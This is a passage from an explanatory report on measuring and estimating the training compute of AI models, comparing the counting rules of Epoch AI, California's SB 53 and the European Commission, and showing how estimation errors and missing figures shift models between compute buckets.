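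Under the Commission's approach, an abandoned run counts only if something from it went into the model. It counts if the developer used its weights as the starting point for the final run, but not if staff learned only which settings to avoid. A model's training compute can therefore be much smaller than the total compute its developer used to create it.

### Which operations count

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute was 3.3e24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake gives 6e25 FLOP, which is 18 times as much and falls in the next bucket up. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both count only active parameters,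 because the computer performs no operations with the inactive ones.

Sources disagree on how to count a model assembled from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission would add up the training compute of all the combined weights, which gives 1e26. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 1e25, which puts the model one bucket lower. They argue that combining models draws on abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create new ones. They admitted that developers could hide compute under this method by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Adding up the compute gives a better measure of the resources behind the model.

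Number formats cause less disagreement. Computers can store each number in a model using 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. Epoch AI, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could double its training compute with the same chips in the same time. The justification is that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit format with the same number of FLOP.

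That argument is weaker for more extreme formats. BitNet, which stores each weight in a single bit, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six FLOP per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, which would lower its training compute figure by more than one and a half orders of magnitude. But they derived that number from energy use rather than a count of operations, so it conflicts with their own advice to treat all formats equally.

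Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP, but some publications count it as one. Qwen3-8B, at 1.7e24 FLOP, would drop to 8.5e23 and into a lower bucket if someone used a figure from such a publication without doubling it. Developers also sometimes calculate intermediate results twice to save memory. Repeating the whole prediction step would raise the count from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out these repeats because they do not improve the model.

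### Three rules side by side

| Item | Epoch AI's documentation | SB 53 | European Commission, for the 1e25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including an earlier base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | In a separate column | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but fits the definition of fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the data is public |
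| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Adjustment for number format | None | None | None |
| Permitted error | Confidence label | None stated | 30% of the reported figure |

Epoch AI's rule is the least clear. Its current documentation describes the main figure as total training compute, including pretraining and any base models, but puts fine-tuning compute in its own column. It treats training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that or clearly uses a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training. Reinforcement learning on a finished base model fits that description. But an older version, the *Epoch Database Guide*, defined the main figure as "pretrain + finetune", although it also had a separate column for fine-tuning. A footnote in Epoch AI's article on compute-based policies likewise describes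 its estimates as the sum of pretraining and post-training, without synthetic data. Anyone who copies a figure from the database should check the notes on that entry to see which stages the figure includes.

The European Commission has two ways of counting training compute. To decide whether a model has passed 1e25, developers add up everything in the table's last column. For models without systemic risk, including those near the 1e23 threshold, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts toward the 1e25 threshold but not the 1e23 one.

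The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows matters most near the edge of a bucket. If a model's reported compute is between about 7.7e24 and 1.43e25, its true compute could be on either side of 1e25. That range covers 27% of an order of magnitude, so if models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the margin leaves the correct bucket uncertain for more than a quarter of them.

### One model under all three rules

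Suppose a developer uses 1e25 FLOP to generate synthetic data, which it keeps private. It then uses 8e25 FLOP to train a base model on this and other data, and another 3e25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The table follows the current wording of Epoch AI's documentation and assumes that SB 53 doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

| Stage | Epoch AI's documentation | SB 53 | European Commission |
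|---|---|---|---|
| After generating the data | 0 | 0 | 1e25 |
| After the base run | 8e25 | 8e25 | 9e25 |
| After reinforcement learning | 8e25, plus 3e25 in a separate column | 1.1e26 | 1.2e26 |
| When the total passes 1e26 | Never | Two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning | One third of the way through reinforcement learning |
| Bucket | 1e25 to 1e26 | Above 1e26 | Above 1e26 |

If Epoch AI added the two stages together, as the footnote describes, its total would match the SB 53 total. The synthetic data doesn't change the final bucket here, but it would if the developer had stopped reinforcement learning at 1.5e25. The total would then be 9.5e25 under SB 53 and 1.05e26 under the Commission's guidelines. With the Commission's 30% margin, a reported 1.2e26 could mean anything from 8.4e25 to 1.56e26. That margin is wider than any of these gaps between rules except the one caused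 by leaving out reinforcement learning.

SB 53 counts intended compute, so it would cover this developer from the start of the base run if the developer had already planned the reinforcement learning. The European Commission likewise expects developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins.

If a second company carried out the reinforcement learning, the result under the one-third rule would depend on whether the synthetic data is counted. With it, the original model's total would be 9e25. The second company would not become the provider, because its 3e25 is exactly a third of that total and the rule requires more than a third. If the first developer had published the synthetic data, the original total would be 8e25 and the second company would become the provider.

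A bucket entry should include its counting rule, for example "above 1e26 (base run and reinforcement learning, without synthetic data)". It is best to store the compute for each stage separately, so that anyone can work out the total under another rule. All the models in a table should follow the same rule, and any entry that cannot should have a note stating the difference.

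## How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute, and how often the bucket is wrong

Developers of closed models often publish none of the numbers needed to calculate training compute. Outsiders then have to estimate it from whatever is public, which may be the size of the model and its training data, the chips and how long they ran, the cost, or only the finished model's test scores. The possible error ranges from a few per cent to a factor of about thirty, depending on the method, so the choice of method affects how far anyone can trust the bucket.

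### Counting operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, this means multiplying six FLOP by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP. If a source states the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens processed, the estimator also has to multiply by the number of passes through the data.

The factor of six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI models, gives a usual range of 5 to 8, depending on the model's design. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range gives 3.2e25 to 5.1e25 FLOP, which is all in the same bucket.

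Estimators can also add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI's guide does this for the original transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. The model used about 3.1e8 FLOP per token to make a prediction. Tripling that to cover the whole training step, then multiplying by 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps, gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 9.6e18, more than a third too high, mainly because about 60 million of the model's 213 million parameters were in lookup tables, which need no multiplication. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables are too small a share to affect the estimate much.

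Guessed inputs cause much larger errors than the formula does. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens but did not give a parameter count. *Compute-intensive models* assumes 200 billion parameters, a figure its notes describe as speculative, and arrives at 1.2e25 FLOP. GLM-4 would fall into the next bucket down if it had fewer than about 167 billion parameters, and its predecessor had 130 billion.

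Even the token count for ByteDance's Doubao-pro rests on several guesses. Epoch AI started from a report of about 500 terabytes of data, assumed a tenth of it was used for training, and converted that to 8.35 trillion tokens. Combined with an unconfirmed count of 500 billion parameters, this gives an estimate of 2.505e25 FLOP. The four digits come from the multiplication and don't reflect the estimate's accuracy.

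### Chips, time and utilisation

The second method works from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, by the chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached. Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020:

1. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 2.16e8 chip-seconds.
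2. A V100 can perform up to 1.25e14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have performed 2.7e22 FLOP at most.
3. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP.

OpenAI published neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI had to assume both. The format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Epoch AI thinks these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

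Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training operations, is usually the weakest part of the estimate. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large training runs, but its more recent assumption for pretraining is 15% to 35%. Few developers publish a measurement. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, only 63 of 3,731 entries include utilisation.

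Published utilisation figures sometimes fall well outside the typical range. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an open model, reports 21% utilisation in pretraining over about 235,000 hours on A100 chips, well below 10% in post-training, and a total of 5.7e22 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% would have estimated 1.06e23 for pretraining alone, which is one bucket too high. An assumed rate can also be too low. *Thomson* (2026) reports 85% utilisation during a model's continued pretraining on long sequences. Using measured rates, its developers put the larger model's compute at 4.6e23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. Both figures are between 1e23 and 1e24, so the flat rate would still have given the right bucket.

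When enough information is public to use both methods, their estimates can be checked against each other. For Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Epoch AI multiplied 1.72 million A100-hours by the chip's peak speed and a utilisation of 40%, and got 7.7e23 FLOP. Counting operations, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, gives 8.4e23 FLOP, about 9% more.

GPT-4's compute can't be checked this way, because OpenAI has confirmed neither set of inputs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that training took 57 million A100-hours, or about 95 days on 25,000 chips. If total compute was 2.1e25, as Epoch AI estimates, utilisation was about 33%. At 15% utilisation, the same chips and time would give 9.6e24, just below the bucket boundary at 1e25.

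Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is how much the training cost. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $40 million buys 20 million hours on H100 chips, which produce 2.8e25 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI used this approach to estimate 1.1e25 FLOP for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI. A rental price 10% higher would have lowered the estimate to 1.0e25, the bottom of its bucket. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence was a comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI turned this into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, which covers almost exactly one bucket.

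The number of chips a company owned is weaker evidence of a model's training compute than the number it used to train that model. On the forum LessWrong, Josh You of Epoch AI disputed a suggestion that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with about 1e26 FLOP. He objected to inferring a model's compute from the budget its developer might have had. He thought 1e26 would have meant training GPT-4o on far more data than its size justified, and that better post-training more naturally explained its improvement over GPT-4. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 for GPT-4o, with a 10% chance that the true value was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher. The disagreement was about whether GPT-4o belonged at the top edge of its bucket or well inside it.

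### Estimating compute from test scores

If a developer reveals nothing about the model, the data or the hardware, the remaining evidence is how well the model performs. Epoch AI calls its method imputation, the statistical term for filling in a missing value from other information:

1. Collect scores on many tests, or benchmarks, for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the logarithm of compute.
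3. Take the score of the model with unknown compute and read off the compute at which the curve reaches that score.
4. Repeat this for every benchmark the model has taken, and use the median of the results.

Epoch AI estimated 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8e25 for GPT-4o in this way. It fitted the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, improves over time, so including older models would have made the estimates too high.

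To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time, estimated each one's compute from the remaining models, and compared the estimate with the true value. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| What Epoch AI held out | True compute | Estimate | Estimate divided by truth | Right bucket? |
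|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 | No |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 | Yes |

Two of the seven estimates are in the wrong bucket, and both put a model above 1e25 that belongs below it. DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error but stays in the right bucket because its true value is at the bottom of that bucket. Seven cases are too few to establish an error rate. The test may also be easier than the real task, because Epoch AI thought the closed models it wanted to estimate were probably more efficient than the Llama 3 family. If so, those models would have needed less compute than the curves indicate, and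 estimates for them would tend to be too high.

The method fails for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before they answer, so their scores reflect computation at the time of use as well as in training. Their training also gets more performance from the same compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them. A curve fitted to older models would therefore attribute a $202 million budget to a developer that had spent $22 million, an overestimate by a factor of about nine, or nearly a whole bucket.

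For these reasons Epoch AI did not impute compute for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was newer than the ones it did estimate this way, and algorithmic progress would probably have made the estimate too high.

Image and video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output. Meta's Movie Gen had used slightly under 1e25 FLOP, and users preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's. Since both companies also had more hardware, Epoch AI judged that both models had probably passed 1e25. Quality alone would have been a poor guide. Recraft V3, an image model, ranked near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025 even though its developer probably lacked the resources for a 1e25 FLOP training run.

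Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores cannot be used to study how compute relates to capability. If a researcher includes them in a plot of benchmark scores against training compute, those models will lie close to the curve because of how their compute was estimated, and the relationship will look tighter than it is. Nor can imputed figures show how efficiently a developer used its compute, because they are calculated by assuming that it got a typical score for the amount it used. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude such models, which they can do with the database field that records the estimation method.

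### Confidence labels

Epoch AI grades its entries with three confidence labels. According to its *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024, so the true value should lie outside the interval one time in ten. Our World in Data reproduces the current label descriptions.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times, either way | Specific technical details from a primary or reliable source |
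| Likely | Within 10 times | A similar method with weaker inputs, such as a detailed leak |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | A best guess, for instance from models with similar capabilities |

The example given for "Confident" is a developer that discloses training on 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that is 3.5e25 to 5.8e25 FLOP, a much narrower range than the label allows.

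A confidence label covers three values: training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. It describes the least certain value recorded, so it can make a compute figure look less certain than it is. *Compute-intensive models* labels GPT-4 "Speculative", which would allow training compute anywhere from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26. But the entry's notes give a 90% range of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25, which would fit within "Confident". The size of GPT-4's training data is known only from secondhand reports.

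An entry can also have a label but no compute figure. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* counted 234 models labelled "Confident" in the database, but only 166 of them had a figure for training compute.

Epoch AI also has a separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which uses different grades: "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". The two sets of grades can conflict. Doubao-pro is "High-precision" in the list, apparently because the estimate came from counting operations, but "Speculative" in *Compute-intensive models*, where the notes show how uncertain the inputs were. The notes are therefore a better guide to how far a single figure can be trusted, with the label as a fallback.

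### The chance of a wrong bucket

A label can be converted into a probability that the bucket is right if the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) on the logarithmic scale. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation σ is the logarithm of the label's factor, divided by 1.645. For "Confident", this is log10(3) / 1.645, or 0.29.

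If x is the logarithm of the estimate, the chance that the true value lies between 10^k and 10^(k+1) is

Φ((k + 1 − x) / σ) − Φ((k − x) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from the middle. An estimate of 2e25 has a logarithm of 25.30. The lower edge, at 25, is 0.30 below it, and the upper edge, at 26, is 0.70 above it. With the "Confident" label these distances are 1.04 and 2.41 standard deviations. About 15% of the curve lies below the lower edge and 1% above the upper one, which leaves 84% in the bucket.

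| Label, for an estimate of 2e25 | σ | Truly below 1e25 | Truly 1e25 to 1e26 | Truly above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 37% | 41% | 22% |

When a compute estimate is labeled "Speculative", its bucket is probably wrong. It is still the best single guess because neither alternative in the table is more likely.

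The chance also depends on where in the bucket the estimate lies.

| Estimate | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 (on the lower edge) | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| 1.2e25 | 61% | 49% | 38% |
| 2e25 | 84% | 56% | 41% |
| 3.16e25 (the middle) | 92% | 59% | 42% |
| 8e25 | 63% | 49% | 38% |
| Average over the whole bucket | 77% | 54% | 40% |

If estimates are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, a bucket spanning a factor of ten is wrong about 23% of the time for "Confident" entries, 46% for "Likely" and 60% for "Speculative". Distance from the nearest bucket edge greatly affects the error rate of a good estimate but hardly changes that of a poor one. A "Confident" estimate of 1.2e25, close to the 1e25 edge, is only slightly more likely to be in the right bucket than a "Likely" estimate in the middle of its bucket.

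Open-ended buckets are less error-prone because the true figure can fall outside them in only one direction. *Compute-intensive models* labels the estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3 "Confident", which gives the model about a 99% chance of being above 1e26.

These percentages are probably too pessimistic for some entries, because the formula uses the label's full width even when compute is the best-known of the three values. With the narrower range from GPT-4's own notes, the chance that GPT-4 belongs between 1e25 and 1e26 rises from 41% to about 93%. The percentages may also be too pessimistic for imputed figures. *Compute-intensive models* labels the imputed figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o "Speculative", but the hold-out test suggests that only about one error in twenty would exceed a factor of five. If that test is a fair guide, an imputed estimate of 2e25 has about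 a 78% chance of being in the right bucket.

A bell curve also leaves out what people know about the hardware of the time. For a "Speculative" estimate of 2e25, it gives a 22% chance that the true figure is above 1e26, even for a model from 2023, when a run of that size would have needed about five times the compute of GPT-4. A reader who rules that out should spread the 22% over the other two buckets in proportion, which raises the middle bucket's chance from 41% to about 53%.

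### The list of models above 1e25

The boundary at 1e25 FLOP gets the most attention because of the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI searched for models above it by reviewing releases from seven companies with enough chips for such a run, then the top of the benchmark leaderboards, then the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more, counting different releases built on the same model as one.

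The list's newest entries date from mid-2025. The page still gave the total as 33 in late November 2026, and there seems to be no newer count. The current number must be higher, because the list omits Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, both trained with far more than 1e25 FLOP.

Even for mid-2025, the count of 33 models above 1e25 could be too low or too high. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believed were below 1e25 but could not confidently rule out. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure, only a judgement that they passed the threshold. That judgement is weak for Sora, because in its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1e24 to 1e26 for Sora Turbo, a version of the same video model, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1e25.

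Of the 25 models with figures, six are between 1.0e25 and 1.2e25. The figure for one of them, Inflection-2, comes from its developer, Inflection AI, and the other five are estimates. Even if all five estimates deserved the "Confident" label, we would expect about two of those models to be below the 1e25 threshold.

### Models close to an edge

Inflection-2.5, the successor to Inflection-2, is one of those five. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Forty percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4e24, which is below the edge. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0e25 because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed on a range of benchmarks.

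That assumption is debatable, since a developer can improve a model without using more compute, and Epoch AI allows for such progress elsewhere in the same list. An estimate based on the ratio is also uncertain, because it depends on the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2.5e25 FLOP, which is well within its estimated range, 40% of that would be exactly the 1e25 threshold. If the ratio is accurate, the chance that Inflection-2.5 passed the threshold is a little over one in three. The lower bucket is therefore the better guess, and a table that uses Epoch AI's figure should at least include a note.

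An error in one figure can carry over to every estimate based on it. Epoch AI also based its estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 partly on GPT-4's figure, because xAI said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times more than Grok-2. A large revision to GPT-4's figure could affect several entries, although Epoch AI also had evidence about the chips that trained Grok-3.

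Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is a borderline case at the next edge, 1e26. Epoch AI put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 1e25 to 4e25, supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be larger, and noted that Opus 4 was larger than Sonnet 4. From this it estimated a range of 5e25 to 2e26 for Opus 4. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 1e26, so the range gives no reason to prefer one bucket over the other. Epoch AI recorded 1.5e26, which puts the model in the higher bucket, because Opus 4 might have been comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

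GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is probably in the wrong bucket. The list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, imputed from benchmark scores. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware when it analysed OpenAI's spending, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low end of both ranges gives 9e25 FLOP at 30% utilisation, and the high end gives about 7e26 at 50%. The middle of each range gives 2.6e26 at 40%, and utilisation would have to fall to about 15% to bring that down to 1e26.

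Epoch AI's later writing also points to the higher bucket. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the training cost of GPT-4.5 to be slightly below that of Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP. But it left 6.4e25 in the list, so its two estimates conflict and it has not formally revised the figure. The sixteen largest entries in *Compute-intensive models* all match the list after rounding, so none of them shows a revision that crosses a bucket edge. For GPT-4.5, the hardware evidence deserves more weight than the figure imputed from benchmark scores. Those scores indicate how much compute a typical model would need to perform as well, so they give too low a figure for any model that gained less than usual from its compute.

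## Why a missing figure is not zero

Training a model always takes some computation, so no trained model has a training compute of zero. Under Epoch AI's older guide, a system must include a learning component to enter the database, which rules out programs that nobody trained. A 0 in the training compute column is therefore always an error. The error is easy to make because about half of all notable models have no figure, and a lot of software treats an empty cell as 0.

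### What an empty cell can mean

Sometimes the developer knows the figure but doesn't publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores large developers on what they reveal, reports that the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. Outsiders may fill the gap with an estimate, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.

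In other cases, nobody has estimated the compute. Epoch AI's database has a parameter count for 2,377 models but a compute figure for only 1,429, so at least 948 models have a parameter count and no compute figure. For some of these, a rough estimate may only require looking up the number of training tokens. Training compute is an optional field in the database, so contributors can leave it blank on purpose.

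People may also know a bound on a model's training compute without knowing the figure. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 127 models known to exceed 1e23 FLOP and 94 more, including Claude 3 and Sora, that probably did. The current database has a separate field for models that may have passed 1e23, and DataHub's *All AI Models*, a third-party copy of the data, has fields for a lower and an upper bound. A reader who looks only at the main compute column will miss these fields.

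Finally, a figure may be missing because the field does not apply. A chess program that follows handwritten rules has no training compute, and a model that nobody fine-tuned has no fine-tuning compute. In Epoch AI's database, 709 entries name a base model that the developer fine-tuned, but only 260 entries have a figure for fine-tuning compute. At least 449 of the blanks are therefore for models fine-tuned with an unknown amount of compute. Most of the other blanks probably mean that the model was not fine-tuned. Writing 0 would be defensible for models that were not fine-tuned, but wrong for those 449.

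Conventions from other columns can mislead people about missing compute figures. In Epoch AI's older guide, the "Exclude" column marks entries to leave out of statistics, and either a blank or a 0 there means that the entry stays in. *What Carries Forward?* scores each model 1 or 0 on whether its documents meet a disclosure standard, and 39 of its 41 entries score 0 for the compute of the final training run. That 0 means "insufficient disclosure", so merging the scores into a table of compute figures would make it look as if 39 models used no training compute.

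### How a blank turns into a zero

Software can turn a missing figure into a zero. In Excel, a formula that only refers to an empty cell returns 0, so copying a column to another sheet by formula fills every gap with a 0. The AVERAGE function skips the blanks in the original column but counts the zeros in the copy, so the two averages differ. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web charts, also turns empty text into 0 when converting it to a number. Analysts sometimes fill gaps with 0 deliberately, to stop a later step from failing.

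Sorting the models into buckets then hides the mistake. Zero is less than 1e23, so the model goes into "below 1e23", which has no lower limit to exclude an impossible value. A blank can end up there even if it never becomes a 0. Python's data tools usually store a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false. A program that checks whether a model reached 1e26, then 1e25, 1e24 and 1e23, and puts whatever is left in the bottom bucket will put every model with a missing figure there, including any that belong at the top.

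The same comparison removes models without a figure from a filtered list, such as all models above 1e25, and the program gives no warning. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its projection of around 30 notable models above 1e26 by the start of 2027. It says its counts are based on models whose compute it can estimate, which are "a subset of all AI models".

Epoch AI's data explorer plots only models that have a training compute estimate, and Our World in Data gives the others no value. Leaving a model off a chart is better than plotting it at zero, but readers can't tell how many models are missing unless the chart includes the number.

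Any sum of compute figures treats a missing figure as zero, even when the software handles blanks correctly. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* sums the estimated compute of notable models and shows the total as shares for the United States, China and the rest of the world. A model without an estimate adds nothing to its country's total, as if it had taken 0 FLOP to train.

A false zero can appear even in prose. One copy of Epoch AI's 2024 page has the sentence "0 large-scale models with known compute have downloadable weights" under a heading stating that almost half of large-scale models have them. The 0 is probably a placeholder that a script should have replaced with the real count. Elsewhere the page refers to 221 models "with known compute", which matches the 127 known models plus the 94 unconfirmed ones.

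A false zero, entered in place of a missing figure, is easy to detect on a logarithmic scale because zero has no logarithm. Excel returns an error for the logarithm of 0, and Python's NumPy library returns minus infinity with a warning. On a linear scale, a false zero is hard to notice because smaller models also lie close to 0. Some analysts add 1 to every figure before taking logarithms, which prevents the error but leaves the false zero in place, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

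### Ten models, four of them unknown

Suppose an analyst has a list of ten models. Six have known training compute: 5e26, 2e26, 6e25, 3e25, 2e25 and 4e24 FLOP. The other four are unknown. The table below shows the results if the analyst counts the unknown models as zero or drops them, and the correct results if all four had taken 1e24 FLOP or all four had taken 3e26 FLOP.

| | Unknowns as zero | Unknowns dropped | Truth if all four took 1e24 | Truth if all four took 3e26 |
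|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 1e26 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| Share below 1e23 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 8.1e25 | 1.4e26 | 8.2e25 | 2.0e26 |
| Median | 1.2e25 | 4.5e25 | 1.2e25 | 2.5e26 |

Dropping the unknown figures instead of counting them as zero moves the mean up one bucket, from 1e25–1e26 to 1e26–1e27. The median nearly quadruples but stays in the same bucket. Counting the unknowns as zero also creates a false group of four very small models.

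Averaging the logarithms is usually the better way to summarise compute, but zeros distort that average far more than an ordinary one. For the six known models, the average logarithm corresponds to 4.9e25 FLOP. If the analyst counts the unknowns as zero and adds 1 to every figure because zero has no logarithm, the average for all ten models corresponds to 2.6e15 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the smallest LaMDA model.

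Most software drops the unknown models by default. An analyst who does the same and reports that 33% of the models are above 1e26 assumes that the unknown models resemble the known ones. The true share in this example could be anything from 20% to 60%. Dropping the unknown models looks more careful than counting them as zero, but it would give a worse estimate if the four unknown models were small, as the column for 1e24 shows. If they were large, both methods would give answers that are too low.

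Whatever the missing figures are, at least 20% of the ten models are above 1e26, and 33% of the models with a known figure are above 1e26. It would be a mistake to shorten the second statement to "33% of models are above 1e26".

Dropping systems with missing figures can also leave very little to analyse. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems to see whether training compute could help predict the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Of these, 43 had a compute figure and 26 had a METR result, but only seven had both.

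### How many models have no figure

The share of models without a figure varies a great deal with the set of models.

| Set of models | Number | Without a compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's whole database | 3,731 | 62% |
| Notable models, December 2026 | 1,102 | About half |
| Known or likely above 1e23, October 2024 | 221 | 43% |
| Costa's sample: closed models | 27 | 70% |
| Costa's sample: open-weight models | 35 | 0% |

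Our World in Data adds that many of the notable models without a figure are the newest leading ones. In Costa's sample, no closed model from 2026 had a compute figure by the 12 August cutoff. At least one later release has a figure, because Epoch AI has estimated the compute for GPT-6 Astra. Given time, outsiders will probably produce estimates for some of the other new models too.

The striking split between closed and open-weight models in Costa's sample may be exaggerated. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis, and called the result an audit sample, not a census. There are surely open-weight models with no compute figure too.

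All 35 open-weight models have a compute figure, even though *What Carries Forward?* found that only two of 41 openly released models met its standard for disclosing compute. If a developer publishes the parameter count and the number of training tokens but no compute figure, anyone can get one by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. In the audit, 37 of the 41 entries met the standard for the size of the training data. Some reports also gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail to earn credit. Whether a cell is empty therefore often depends more on whether the developer publishes these inputs than on whether it states the total.

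No published series seems to show what share of each year's notable models lack a compute figure. The nearest substitute is *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which covers 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 and records whether each developer had released enough information for outsiders to estimate the model's environmental impact. Developers had done so for only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018. Disclosure improved from 2019 to 2022 and then fell, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new notable models were again in the "no disclosure" group.

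That measure is only a rough guide to compute figures. Luccioni and colleagues counted a model as disclosed if its weights were public, even if nothing was known about its training, but Epoch AI has estimated the compute of many models whose developers disclosed little. Other evidence still fits the trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 45 of 95 notable models released in 2025 were available only through an online interface for programmers, which has become steadily more common since 2020. It also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need these details to estimate compute.

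Open developers are also disclosing less. *What Carries Forward?* compared successive releases within ten model families. The later release lost credit for a compute disclosure in ten cases and gained credit in six. OLMo 3 lost the credit OLMo 2 had earned for stating the compute of its final training run, although both belong to the fully open group, whose developers also release training code and data.

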